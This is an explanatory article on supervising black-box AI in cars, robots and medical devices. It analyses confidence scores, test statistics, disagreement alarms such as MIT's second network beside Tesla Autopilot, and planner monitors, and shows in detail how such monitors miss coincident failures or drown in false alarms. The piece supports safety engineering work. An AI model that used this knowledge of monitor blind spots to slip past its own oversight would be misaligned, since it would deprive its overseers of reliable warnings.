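# Supervising black-box AI systems where errors can cost lives

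## Why an opaque system's failures go unnoticed, and who can notice them

A black-box system is one whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose inner workings they cannot usefully inspect. Many of the AI systems that now drive cars, control machines and read medical scans are black boxes. Engineers trained a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, until its outputs matched a large collection of examples. Nobody wrote rules for turning a camera image into a steering angle. The method works well enough that people now rely on it where errors can cost lives. But when the network is wrong, its output, such as a steering angle or a label on a scan, usually looks just like a correct one. An error that the system does not signal is called a silent failure. Catching one requires evidence from outside the primary system, which is the system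 that does the task.

### Two senses of "black box"

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), an essay against using opaque models for such decisions, distinguishes two kinds of black box. A model may be too complicated for anyone to understand, or its owner may keep it secret.

Deep neural networks are opaque because they are complex. An engineer can print out every number in the network and still have no idea why it labeled a certain shadow "pedestrian". Explanation software helps less than its name suggests. As the essay points out, such an "explanation" is usually a separate model that reproduces most of the original's behavior. That model may well behave differently from the original on the rare inputs where errors hurt people.

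A system can be opaque because its maker keeps information about it secret. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, examined the public summaries of 691 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by July 2023. They found no study design in 46.7% of the summaries, no sample size in 53.3% and no patient demographics in 95.5%. Only 24% gave the device's sensitivity, the share of real cases that it detects, which is one of the first things a doctor relying on it would want to know. Makers put test data online for 28.4% of devices cleared from 2021 on, up from 1.6% before, but reported a safety assessment for only 13.4%, down from 36.8%. A later census, which runs to December 2025, has its finding in its title, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.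 A figure missing from a public summary may exist in the maker's files, but the hospital that buys the device does not have it, so the device is a black box to the hospital regardless of how it works internally.

Carmakers differ widely in how much they publicly disclose about crashes. Companies must report crashes of their automated cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Tesla long asked the agency to redact parts of its robotaxi reports as confidential business information. When the details came out in 2026, they suggested that a remote operator had been driving the car in at least two crashes in Austin, Texas, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Outsiders could not have learned this from the redacted reports. Electrek, a news site on electric vehicles, found that Tesla had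 also blacked out the narrative on 99.9% of its reports of crashes involving its driver-assistance systems every year since 2019, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted essentially none.

Disclosure would end the secrecy but would not make the system less complex. It would still help a supervisor a good deal, because a supervisor can count failures and look for patterns in them without understanding any of the network's parameters.

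A setting is safety-critical when a failure can injure or kill. That depends on the use and hardly at all on the software, since the same kind of image classifier can sort holiday photos or look for bleeding in a brain. It also depends on the whole machine. In a car, information passes from sensors through perception and planning to the brakes, and some of it can be lost at every step. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that a strong benchmark score for one model does not establish that the complete system behaves correctly, or that it fails safely when conditions change.

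### Why the system's own confidence is a poor alarm

Most classifiers output a percentage along with each label. The simplest supervisor, which raises an alarm whenever that percentage is low, works badly because of how the percentage is calculated.

For each class, the network first computes a raw score, which can be any number. A formula named softmax then turns the scores into percentages. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

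$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_k}}$$

Suppose a car's classifier has only three classes and scores an object 8 for pedestrian, 2 for cyclist and 1 for traffic cone. Raising e to each score gives about 2,981, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to about 2,991. Dividing each power by that total gives 99.7% for pedestrian, 0.25% for cyclist and 0.09% for traffic cone.

These figures are shares of one total, so they must sum to 100%, and no share is set aside for "none of the above". If the object is a mattress that fell off a truck, the formula still divides 100% among pedestrian, cyclist and cone. The result also depends only on the differences between scores. Subtracting 100 from each score gives −92, −98 and −99, and pedestrian still comes out at 99.7%. An input that matches all three classes very poorly can therefore produce the same near-certainty as a textbook pedestrian,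 as long as it matches one class slightly better than the others.

The mattress is an out-of-distribution input, meaning it is unlike the data the engineers trained the network on. Training pushes the network's scores toward sensible values on the training examples but does little to constrain them on other inputs.

Object detectors, which draw boxes around things in an image, can partly avoid this problem because they discard any box whose confidence falls below a threshold. But developers typically choose that threshold for the best results on familiar objects. According to *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), the detector can then either give an unfamiliar object a known label with confidence above the threshold or ignore it. Neither error produces an alarm. For a car, ignoring the object may be worse, since the planning software then acts as if the road were empty. A stricter threshold does not solve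 the problem for objects that closely resemble a known class. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) concludes that high confidence in such cases does not imply enough evidence for the class that the network picked.

Engineers can check a system's confidence percentages against past data and adjust them until the system is calibrated, meaning that the percentages match how often it succeeds. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) defines a calibrated robot as one that succeeds on 80% of all attempts on which its stated confidence is 80%, and likewise for every other value. But calibration is specific to the inputs a system receives, and a change in those inputs can undo it.

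In *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a safety predictor's confidence on a DonkeyCar, a small physical self-driving car, on a track. The predictor was a network that took one camera image and output the probability that the car would still be safe a given number of steps later. The researchers introduced four disturbances that had not occurred in training: darkness, blur, a steering bias and a processing delay. They measured expected calibration error, roughly the average gap between stated confidence and actual frequency. The gap was 0.184, or about 18 percentage points, with the best existing correction, and their own method reduced it to 0.116.

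The method used a second network, trained to compress and redraw normal track images, to redraw each new one. A poor copy indicated an unfamiliar scene, and the method then shrank the predictor's raw scores to pull extreme percentages toward the middle. (Halving the scores 8, 2 and 1 from the example above lowers 99.7% to 92.6%.) Even steering faults showed up this way, because a car that steers badly soon drifts to places with unfamiliar views. The improvement therefore came from evidence that the predictor's own confidence did not contain. The test used only one toy-sized car, and an error of almost 12 points remained.

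Even good calibration would not be enough, because a useful alarm needs confidence to be lower on the attempts that are going to fail. A robot that completes 58% of its tasks and reports 58% confidence on every attempt is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no warning of which attempts will fail. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) tested whether confidence was lower on failures in OpenVLA, a model that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs the movements of a robot arm. The model succeeded in 58 of 100 simulated test attempts. Godwin measured how often a failed attempt had lower confidence than a successful one, using a score known as AUROC, where chance gives 0.5 and a perfect alarm gives 1. The model's own confidence scored 0.4485, so it was, if anything, slightly higher on the failures.

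Retraining the model on examples of its own successes and failures raised the score to 0.739 on average, but task success fell from 58% to 55%. A very small separate program that read the original network's internal activity, without changing its behavior, reached 0.644. There were too few attempts for Godwin to establish that retraining was better, and all the results came from one model in simulation. Even at 0.739, about a quarter of the pairs of one success and one failure were ranked in the wrong order, which makes it risky to rely on confidence alone.

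### Why testing cannot remove the need for supervision

If a system cannot flag its own failures, its developer might still hope to show by testing that they are too rare to matter. Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, that the trials are independent, and that *n* of them pass without a failure. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the less likely the clean run, so the highest failure rate still compatible with it, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that would give a clean run only 5% of the time:

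$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is nearly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. By this "rule of three", after *n* trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is no higher than about 3 in *n*.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) presented the rule to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations in which no patient lost life or limb to a major blood vessel injury. Depending on the size of the series, those records were compatible with a true risk of 0.4% to 12%. The approximation is close even for small series, giving 15% for 20 patients when the exact figure is 14%.

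The US had 1.02 traffic deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in the first half of 2026, according to Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, which cites NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. By the same rule, setting 3/*n* equal to that rate, an automated car would have to drive about 294 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier than average traffic. If one death occurred along the way, the distance needed would rise to about 465 million miles.

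Kalra and Paddock made this calculation in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, using a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and got 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, instead of just bounding it, the same fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles over about 400 years and record about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety before release by test driving alone. Waymo's driverless fleet has since covered hundreds of millions of miles, but on public streets, so the evidence came after the cars were already in use. The rule also applies only to one fixed system under constant conditions. After a major software update, or a move to a city with snow, the old miles count only as far as someone can argue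 that nothing relevant has changed.

Aviation sets a much stricter standard, which would take impractically long to verify by testing. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991), written at NASA's Langley Research Center, starts from the customary requirement that a life-critical system have a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours. Butler and Finelli note that software does not wear out. Its faults are present from the start and cause failures when particular inputs trigger them, so a tester who treats the software as a black box can only run it and count failures. At one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, the average wait for a failure is 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.14 million years with one copy running. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would take 114 years, and because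 a single failure is weak evidence, a statistically sound test would take about three times as long.

At 25 miles per hour, the American road death rate is roughly 2.6 deaths per ten million hours, about 2,500 times the rate in Butler and Finelli's example. That is why accumulating miles can provide useful evidence about the safety of a big fleet of cars, but the same approach doesn't work for an aircraft control system.

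Butler and Finelli also considered whether fixing faults during testing might shorten it. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 to 0.0008 over five rounds of repair. Extending that trend, they estimated that 17 bugs would have to be removed before the program reached one failure in a billion hours, even if it handled only one input per minute. Finding the last bug would take about 22 billion test cases, or 42 years at a thousand times normal speed. A neural network is harder to repair because its faults are not confined to separate lines of code. Retraining it to fix one behavior can disturb others, as the drop in OpenVLA's success rate may illustrate.

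The remaining option was redundancy, running several programs that do the same job. If they fail independently, the chance that two fail at once is the product of two small numbers, so modest testing of each could support a very strong claim about the whole system. But experiments have found that separately built programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, and testing cannot rule this out at the failure rates that matter. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. With independent failures, two programs would fail on the same input about once in 10 billion hours. If the true rate were a thousand times higher, a century of testing would most likely still find no such failure.

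The same arithmetic applies to the supervisor, which can also fail and whose failures are just as hard to count. At best, a supervisor is simple enough for engineers to check by reasoning as well as by testing, or has evidence that the primary system lacks.

### Who can raise the alarm, and at what price

That evidence can come from several sources. A person can watch the road or the scan as well as the system's output, and step in if needed. A second system, built separately for the same task, can process the same input, and if the two disagree, at least one is wrong. A safety monitor, an automatic check that is often much simpler than the primary system, can test each proposed action against fixed limits. If an action fails, the monitor can pass control to a simpler fallback controller or bring the machine to a safe state, such as a standstill. Outsiders with their own evidence, such as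 a regulator with crash reports or a bystander with a camera, can later establish failures that neither the system nor its maker flagged.

Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt (2026) give a small example of the disagreement method in *SAM3-O2D2*. When an object detector outputs "pedestrian", they prompt a separate image model, SAM3, to detect pedestrians in the same picture. If SAM3 detects none at that spot, they treat the object as out-of-distribution.

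This can go wrong in two ways. A missed failure occurs when the primary system is wrong and the supervisor raises no alarm, for example because the detector and SAM3 both mistake a mattress for a pedestrian. A false alarm occurs when the supervisor raises an alarm although the primary system is right, for example because SAM3 overlooks a real pedestrian that the detector found.

A supervisor can nearly always reduce missed errors by accepting more false alarms, and vice versa. For example, a scan reader might err on 100 of 10,000 scans, and a sensitive supervisor might catch 90 of those errors. If the supervisor also objects to 5% of the 9,900 correct readings, it raises 495 false alarms, and more than five of every six alarms waste a doctor's time. A less sensitive supervisor that objects to only 1% of correct readings raises 99 false alarms, but it may catch only 60 of the errors, so 40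 patients go home with a wrong result instead of 10. These numbers are invented, but false alarms typically outnumber caught errors wherever errors are rare, because there are so many more correct outputs to object to.

Every kind of supervisor has to balance the risk of intervening needlessly against the risk of intervening too late or not at all. A test driver who grabs the wheel at each odd movement will interrupt many harmless ones, but waiting to be sure may take too long. When a second system checks the first, the designer has to decide how large a disagreement between them counts as a sign of error. Tightening the limits on a safety monitor blocks more dangerous actions but also stops the machine needlessly more often. A regulator that investigates every complaint will use most of its staff's time on complaints that reveal no fault, but if it waits for a clear pattern, the fault stays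 on the road in the meantime.

Whether to prefer false alarms or missed dangers depends on how much harm each does, and false alarms usually do some. A car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash. People who get mostly false alarms also learn to dismiss them, and eventually they dismiss real ones too.

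## Disagreement as an alarm: a second neural network beside Tesla Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed, while the driver has to watch the road and take over when the system fails. The early version gave drivers very little information about its limits or errors. In *Arguing Machines*, Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put a second neural network with its own camera in a Tesla and treated a large difference between the network's steering and Autopilot's as a reason to alert the driver. They needed no access to Tesla's software.

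The arrangement adds three parts to the primary system: a second system, an arbitrator and a human. The second system, trained for the same task without any interaction with the primary, processes the same situation. The arbitrator, a short piece of ordinary software, measures how far the two outputs differ. If the difference exceeds a fixed threshold, the human decides the case. Otherwise, the primary system's output takes effect without human review. The second system only triggers the alarm and never overrules the primary. The threshold determines how much human attention the supervision requires.

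### The test on photographs

Fridman and colleagues first tested the idea on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, served as the black box, and an older classifier called VGG-16 served as the second system. Both classified the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. The arbitrator raised an alarm whenever the two networks' first choices differed, so this test had no threshold to adjust. They differed on 11,645 images, or 23.3%.

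The researchers measured two error rates. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the network's first guess is wrong. Top-5 error is the share for which the correct label is not among its five best guesses.

| Method | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 alone | 25.2% | 8.0% |
| VGG-16 alone | 29.0% | 10.1% |
| Both networks combined, no human | 24.4% | 7.8% |
| Human checks 23.3% of images, chosen at random | 19.3% | 6.2% |
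| Human checks the 23.3% on which the networks disagree | 10.7% | 2.8% |

Having a person correct almost a quarter of the images will lower the error rate however the images are chosen, so the fair comparison is with random checking. Checking 23% of the images at random would remove about 23% of the errors. Checking the images on which the two systems disagreed removed more than half of the errors for the same amount of human work.

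The 10.7% follows from two other figures in the paper. Precision, the share of alarms that point to a real error, was 62.4%. Recall, the share of all errors that trigger an alarm, was 57.6%. ResNet-50 was wrong on 25.2% of 50,000 images, or about 12,600. Of the 11,645 alarms, 62.4% were justified, which makes about 7,270 errors caught, and 7,270 is 57.6% of 12,600 once rounding is allowed for. About 5,330 errors remain, which is 10.7% of 50,000. In one line:

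$$25.2\% \times (1 - 0.576) \approx 10.7\%$$

For top-5 error, recall was 64.6%, so the rate of undetected errors was 8.0% × (1 − 0.646) = 2.8%. Precision was only 22.2%, because two networks with different first choices can both have the correct label among their five guesses.

On the 5,330 misclassified images that went undetected, both networks chose the same wrong label. There were more of these coincident failures, in which two systems fail on the same input, than there would be if the networks erred independently. The human never sees these images, so a more skillful one would not catch the errors. In the abstract of their 2018 revision of the paper, Fridman and colleagues wrote that disagreement is sufficient to "arbitrarily improve" the accuracy of the whole pipeline. Their own test contradicts this, because with these two networks top-1 error cannot fall below 10.7% unless the human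 also checks images on which the networks agree. They dropped the word "arbitrarily" when they presented the work at a workshop in 2019.

The 10.7% figure is a best case because it assumes a human who never errs, and nobody looked at the disputed photographs to test that. If the human were wrong on 10% of them, top-1 error would rise to 13.0% and top-5 error to about 5.1%. The scheme would stop helping if the human were wrong on 62.4% of the disputed images by the top-1 measure, or 22.2% by the top-5 measure. These are the precision figures, the rates at which ResNet-50 itself is wrong on disputed images. Handing over a case is worthwhile only if the human does better on such cases than the machine, and disputed cases are likely to be the difficult ones.

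The table also lets us estimate which network was right in the disputes. VGG-16 made about 14,500 top-1 errors. In around 5,330 of those, ResNet-50 gave the same wrong label, and in about 4,380 ResNet-50 was right. The remaining 4,790 or so must be disputes in which both networks were wrong, with different labels. So ResNet-50 was right in about 38% of the disputes, VGG-16 in 21%, and neither in 41%. Believing the second system, VGG-16, whenever it disagreed would have made the results worse. This is why the method needs a human, and it is consistent with the small improvement the researchers found when they combined the two networks without one.

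### A second network for steering

The driving test used the first generation of Autopilot, which had cameras and software from Mobileye, as the primary system. The data came from 16 Teslas that MIT had been recording during their owners' ordinary driving. Fridman and colleagues used 420 hours in which Autopilot was controlling both speed and steering, or about 45 million video frames. These hours included 6,500 disengagements, in which control passed from Autopilot back to the driver. Drivers initiated some of these, and Autopilot initiated others.

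The second system was a fairly small neural network with five convolutional layers, which pick out local patterns in an image, and four more layers that reduce those patterns to a single number, the steering angle. Training adjusted the network to minimize the squared difference between its angle and the one the car had used. Because cars mostly go straight, a network trained on all the frames could have scored well by hardly ever turning. The researchers therefore limited the number of frames from each one-degree range of steering between 10 degrees left and 10 degrees right. This left about 100,000 frames for training and 50,000 for validation.

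They compared five ways of presenting the road to the network, each as a small picture of 256 by 144 pixels with three channels (an ordinary color image has three, for red, green and blue):

- a single color frame;
- the same frame with its edges already traced;
- three gray frames, namely the current one and those from 10 and 20 frames earlier;
- the current frame minus the frames 1, 5 and 10 frames earlier;
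- the changes over three successive stretches of 10 frames, covering the last second.

The single color frame gave the largest steering error, and the successive changes between frames gave the smallest. Subtracting one frame from another removes whatever stayed the same and leaves what moved, such as lane markings sliding past the car. The network that used these changes as input became the second system.

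To compare the two steering angles, the researchers used what they call a disagreement function, and they kept it simple on purpose. It first limits each angle to the range from −10 to 10 degrees and divides by 10, which gives a number between −1 and 1. It then takes the difference between the two numbers for every video frame and adds up the differences over one second, or 30 frames. If the total exceeds a threshold δ, the function classifies the moment as challenging. Writing *a* for Autopilot's scaled angle and *b* for the network's, and taking "difference" to mean its size regardless of direction, the test is

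$$\sum_{i=1}^{30} |a_i - b_i| > \delta$$

The best threshold was 10. If Autopilot steers straight ahead while the network's angle is 4 degrees to the left, the scaled difference is 0.4 per frame, which adds up to 12 over a second and triggers the alarm. A steady gap of 3 degrees adds up to only 9 and does not trigger it. Larger differences trigger the alarm sooner. If one system goes straight and the other turns by 10 degrees or more, the total reaches the threshold in a third of a second. But the limit of 10 degrees also hides some disagreements. If Autopilot turns 12 degrees and the network's angle is 40 degrees in the same direction, both count as 1 and the measured disagreement is zero. That would hardly matter on a straight highway, but it could on a tight ramp.

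The researchers also built a version that ran live in a Tesla Model S. A dashboard webcam filmed the road at 30 frames per second, and a small onboard computer ran the steering network and read the actual steering angle from the car's internal data network. A 23-inch screen over the center console showed the network's angle and the car's, with a red "disagreement detected" warning when they differed severely. The screen updated less than 200 milliseconds after the camera captured an image. Fridman and colleagues write that, during a demonstration in evening rush hour, the system appeared to work reliably and to help warn the driver of difficult situations several times. The demonstration shows that the equipment can run in real time, but they give no count of false alarms or missed failures, so it provides little evidence of how good the warnings are.

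### Two versions of the 90.4% figure

The study's best-known result, 90.4%, means two different things in the same paper. In the abstract, Fridman and colleagues report that they can predict 90.4% of the disengagements "labeled by human annotators as challenging and needing human supervision". This suggests that people had sorted the disengagements and that the alarm came before nine out of ten of the hard ones. In the body, they instead treat all 6,500 disengagements as cases that a human handled better, and 90.4% is the alarm's accuracy on a set of short test windows.

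They drew these windows evenly from "disengagement periods", which ran from five seconds before a disengagement to one second after it, and from ordinary driving, which was everything else. They then measured how often the alarm stayed silent in disengagement periods and how often it sounded in ordinary driving. At a threshold of 10, these two error rates averaged 9.6%, which gives an accuracy of 90.4%. The average doesn't show how many disengagements the alarm caught, because it would be the same if the alarm missed 17.2% of them and sounded falsely 2% of the time, or the reverse.

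The choice of windows may also have made the alarm look better than it is. One second of each disengagement period, a sixth of the total, comes after the disengagement the alarm is supposed to predict, when the driver may already be steering. The function would then be comparing the network with the driver instead of Autopilot, and a driver who takes over to change course will steer differently from a network that has learned to keep the lane.

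A disengagement is an imperfect sign that Autopilot was failing, since a driver who wants to take the next exit also has to take over. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) reports that Tesla users also switch the system off because of discomfort or other people's reactions. In a later MIT study, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, people did review the recordings of 18,928 disengagements and identified 8,729 "tricky situations", which is at most 46%. If the earlier data were similar, drivers needed no warning for more than half of the disengagements that the alarm was credited with predicting.

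### Why most of the alarms would be false

Half of the test windows came from disengagement periods, which are rare on the road. Each period lasts 6 seconds, so 6,500 of them fill 39,000 seconds if none overlap, or 2.6% of the 1,512,000 seconds in 420 hours. Fridman and colleagues do not work out what this means for a driver, but assuming that both error rates were 9.6% allows a rough calculation.

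The alarm would then be on for 90.4% of the 39,000 seconds around disengagements, or about 35,300 seconds. It would also be on for 9.6% of the remaining 1,473,000 seconds, or about 141,400 seconds. The share of alarm time that is justified is

$$\frac{35{,}300}{35{,}300 + 141{,}400} \approx 20\%$$

So only about one alarm in five would be right, even though the detector classifies 90.4% of the test windows correctly. The alarm would be on for seven minutes in an hour of driving, and more than five and a half of those minutes would be false. If only 46% of the disengagements were truly challenging, and the alarm predicted those no better than the others, about one alarm in eleven would point to a real difficulty.

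The result depends heavily on assuming that the two error rates are equal. If 2% were false alarms and 17.2% were missed disengagements, which gives the same average, about half of the alarms would be right. If the two figures were swapped, 13% would be. The calculation also counts each second separately, while a driver would experience several consecutive seconds of alarm as one warning. If false alarms were mostly brief and true ones lasted longer, the share of warnings that were right would be smaller than the share of seconds.

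Disengagements were also frequent, at about one every four minutes. Failures that could kill someone are far rarer, and the same detector would do much worse on them. Suppose that a dangerous 6-second period occurs once in 100 hours of driving, a made-up rate that may well be too high. With both error rates still at 9.6%, only about one second of alarm in 6,400 would be justified. For half of the alarm time to be justified, false alarms could total no more than about 5.4 seconds in those 100 hours, a false-alarm rate of 0.0015%. For failures this rare, reducing false alarms matters far more than improving detection, because even perfect detection would add only 0.6 seconds of justified alarm.

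This problem was mild on ImageNet because ResNet-50 was wrong on a quarter of the images, so there were plenty of errors to find, and people could review the images without time pressure. A driver would have only seconds to respond to an alarm, after hearing mostly false ones.

### What the second network learned

Fridman and colleagues describe the second network as independently trained. It had no access to Autopilot's software, but it learned to steer from recordings of Autopilot, with Autopilot's steering treated as the correct answer for every frame. The network is therefore closer to an imitation of Autopilot than to an independent second driver.

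The second network is least able to catch errors that Autopilot makes habitually. For example, if Autopilot regularly follows the wrong line where a lane divides, and the training data contains enough examples of this, the second network will learn to do the same and the two will not disagree.

The two systems can still disagree for other reasons. The road may look unlike anything in the training data, so the second network no longer imitates Autopilot well. The alarm then indicates an unfamiliar scene, much as a badly redrawn track image did in the DonkeyCar experiment by Mao and colleagues. Autopilot may also depart from its usual behavior, for example because it has briefly lost the lane markings. The second network might still keep the lane, because it uses a different camera position and a full second of video, and the disagreement would then be evidence of an error. Or the small network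 may simply be inaccurate. The 90.4% figure does not distinguish these causes. A more informative experiment would train the second network on human steering instead and check whether its alarms improved.

If unfamiliarity is the main cause, that is a weakness, because an unfamiliar scene need not be dangerous. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested several warning signals for driving models and found that measures of how novel the camera image was were nearly useless for predicting failures. A monitor trained on examples of failures, using the planner's internal representation, did much better. The study also counted as a failure any planned path that ended more than 10 degrees off a human driver's heading. By that definition, the navigation command alone, such as "turn left", predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.795, where guessing would give 0.5. Large differences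 in heading are common in turns and rare on straight roads, so a signal can look good merely by detecting turns. A steering-based alarm like MIT's could benefit in the same way, so a sensible baseline would be how well the steering angle alone predicts disengagements.

### Later tests of disagreement

Newer driving systems plan a path several seconds ahead, and researchers have tested whether disagreement among such planners predicts collisions. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Xiong, Liu and colleagues retrained parts of two planners, UniAD and VAD, five times each from different random starting points. They ran the copies on recordings of real driving and counted a plan as colliding if it came within a meter of another road user. The simplest measure of disagreement, the scatter of the five planned end points, predicted collisions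 only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.599 for UniAD and 0.627 for VAD.

Five copies of a planner can disagree about speed when all their plans are safe, and they can agree on a path that leads into a bus. The copies also shared the parts of the network that detect other road users, so if one copy missed an object, the others were likely to miss it too. Undetected objects were involved in 11% to 21% of the collisions across the study's four planners.

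In another version, each copy checked its own plan against its own predictions of where other road users would go, and the share of copies that predicted a collision served as the warning. This more specific check raised the AUROC to 0.815 for UniAD and 0.700 for VAD. A single monitor did best, with an AUROC of about 0.90 on both planners. It had been trained on examples of colliding plans and used both the planner's internal signals and its predicted paths.

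Even this monitor had the false-alarm problem. Xiong and colleagues counted separate alarms, as a driver would experience them. The monitor caught 34% to 54% of collision episodes, depending on the planner, at one false alarm every two minutes, and 71% to 84% at one every 30 seconds. These collisions occurred only in plans that nobody carried out, about every 26 to 45 seconds, far more often than a car on the road could crash. The test covered only 50 minutes of driving, too little to measure a false-alarm rate as low as one an hour.

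In simulated emergencies, where the alarm made the car brake, the monitor cut UniAD's collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%. Every scenario in that simulator was dangerous by design, so the test could not measure needless braking in normal traffic.

Disagreement between a single planner's successive plans can also serve as an alarm. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, measured how abruptly a planner's recent plans and controls changed, and compared this signal with a monitor that used the planner's internal representations. They tested how well each predicted collisions, traffic violations and wrong turns within the next two seconds, using three planners in simulation. The plan-change signal had an AUROC of 0.715 to 0.810, which is respectable for a signal available from outside the system. The internal monitor scored 0.833 to 0.868. With false alarms limited to 5% of ordinary frames,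 the internal monitor flagged 30% to 56% of the frames before a failure, compared with 15% to 28% for the plan-change signal.

But the internal monitor's advantage was not consistent. When the researchers set the alarm thresholds in advance on separate routes, as a real deployment would require, plan changes gave warning of 60% of the DriveTransformer planner's failures, while the internal monitor gave warning of only 44%. The internal monitor also needs access to the system's internals, which MIT did not have for Autopilot. An outsider who can observe only the steering has to rely on a signal like disagreement with a second system.

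Some recent driving models also write out their reasoning before planning a path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) checked whether the path matched the reasoning. Among cases where human reviewers judged the reasoning reliable, seven of nine unsafe paths contradicted it, but the other two matched it. False alarms were common. The reasoning was reliable in only 100 of 150 cases, so this check also needs supervision.

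*Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (Bernardino and Aparicio, 2026) used simulated classifiers to study which cases to send to human reviewers when they can check only 10% of them. Sending the cases with the most disagreement caught 13 to 65 percentage points fewer errors than sending those where the averaged prediction was most uncertain. This is because classifiers can agree on a prediction that is very uncertain. If they all give the same label a probability of 55%, they agree perfectly, but the label is only a little more reliable than a coin toss. A group whose probabilities range from 80% to 99% disagrees more and is more likely to be right. The simulation assumed well-behaved errors, however, and real networks can be confidently wrong. MIT's arbitrator could not have used the averaged uncertainty anyway, because Autopilot's output was only a steering angle.

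The most encouraging results come from robots, in a setting where false alarms do little harm. *RESETTLE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used robot controllers that generate movements starting from random noise, so running one twice on the same image can give different movements. If the two differed by more than a set amount at two consecutive decisions, the robot briefly moved toward a position from a successful demonstration of the same task, then returned to normal control. On a benchmark of 10,030 simulated cases, this raised three controllers' success rates from 49.3% to 58.0%, 70.0% to 73.7%, and 80.2% to 84.6%. These gains reflect the correction as well as the alarm. A needless correction lasts only one control step, so the threshold can be low without annoying people. Chen and colleagues note that disagreement indicates an unstable choice of action but does not test whether the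 action is correct.

That distinction matters when the world changes in a way that the networks have not learned to detect. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three networks to predict what happens when a simulated robot pushes a block. Under familiar conditions and one step ahead, disagreement among the three identified the worst quarter of predictions with an AUROC of 0.80. When the researchers made the floor slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its normal size, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its normal level. An alarm set to sound falsely in 5% of normal runs sounded in only 2% of the slippery ones. A change in the lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement the most.

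Khan and Šiljak traced this to which information the networks used. Each network received three successive frames, but removing all signs of the block's motion from them hardly changed the predictions. The friction had always been the same in the training data, so training didn't require the networks to learn how the block responded to a push. All three kept predicting a normal floor, and so they agreed. Khan and Šiljak therefore doubt that adding more varied networks would help if those networks ignored the same evidence. Their experiment was limited to one simulated task and three networks with much less training than the published model they were based on, though that model also ignored the block's motion.

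The slippery floor did roughly double a simpler signal, the difference between what a network predicted and what the camera showed one step later. This signal compares the prediction with an observation instead of a second prediction, but it is available only after the robot has acted.

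## Do independently built systems fail independently? The Knight–Leveson experiment and today's neural networks

A disagreement alarm does not go off when both systems make the same mistake. How often that happens depends on whether separately built systems fail independently. Software engineers faced this question long before neural networks, with N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the majority answer is used. Engineers expected very high reliability because they multiplied the programs' failure rates, which is justified only if the programs fail independently.

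By the mid-1980s the technique was in use. Two separate programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs stayed too far apart. Railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden, turned red when two programs disagreed. Nobody had properly tested the assumption that the programs in such systems would fail independently.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

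In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, all seniors or graduate students, each wrote a Pascal program for a simplified antimissile system. The program had to read up to 100 radar echoes as points on a plane, check fifteen geometric conditions (for example, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and decide whether to unlock the launch of an interceptor. The problem came from an aerospace company. Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification because an earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in it. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other.

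To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set, because a common set would have filtered out faults that the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. For each input they compared 241 yes-or-no results with those of a 28th program, which had been tested several million times, and counted any difference as a failure. They estimated that the million inputs, each an unusual radar event, represented about twenty years of operation.

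The 27 programs were reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%, and the average failure rate was 0.07%.

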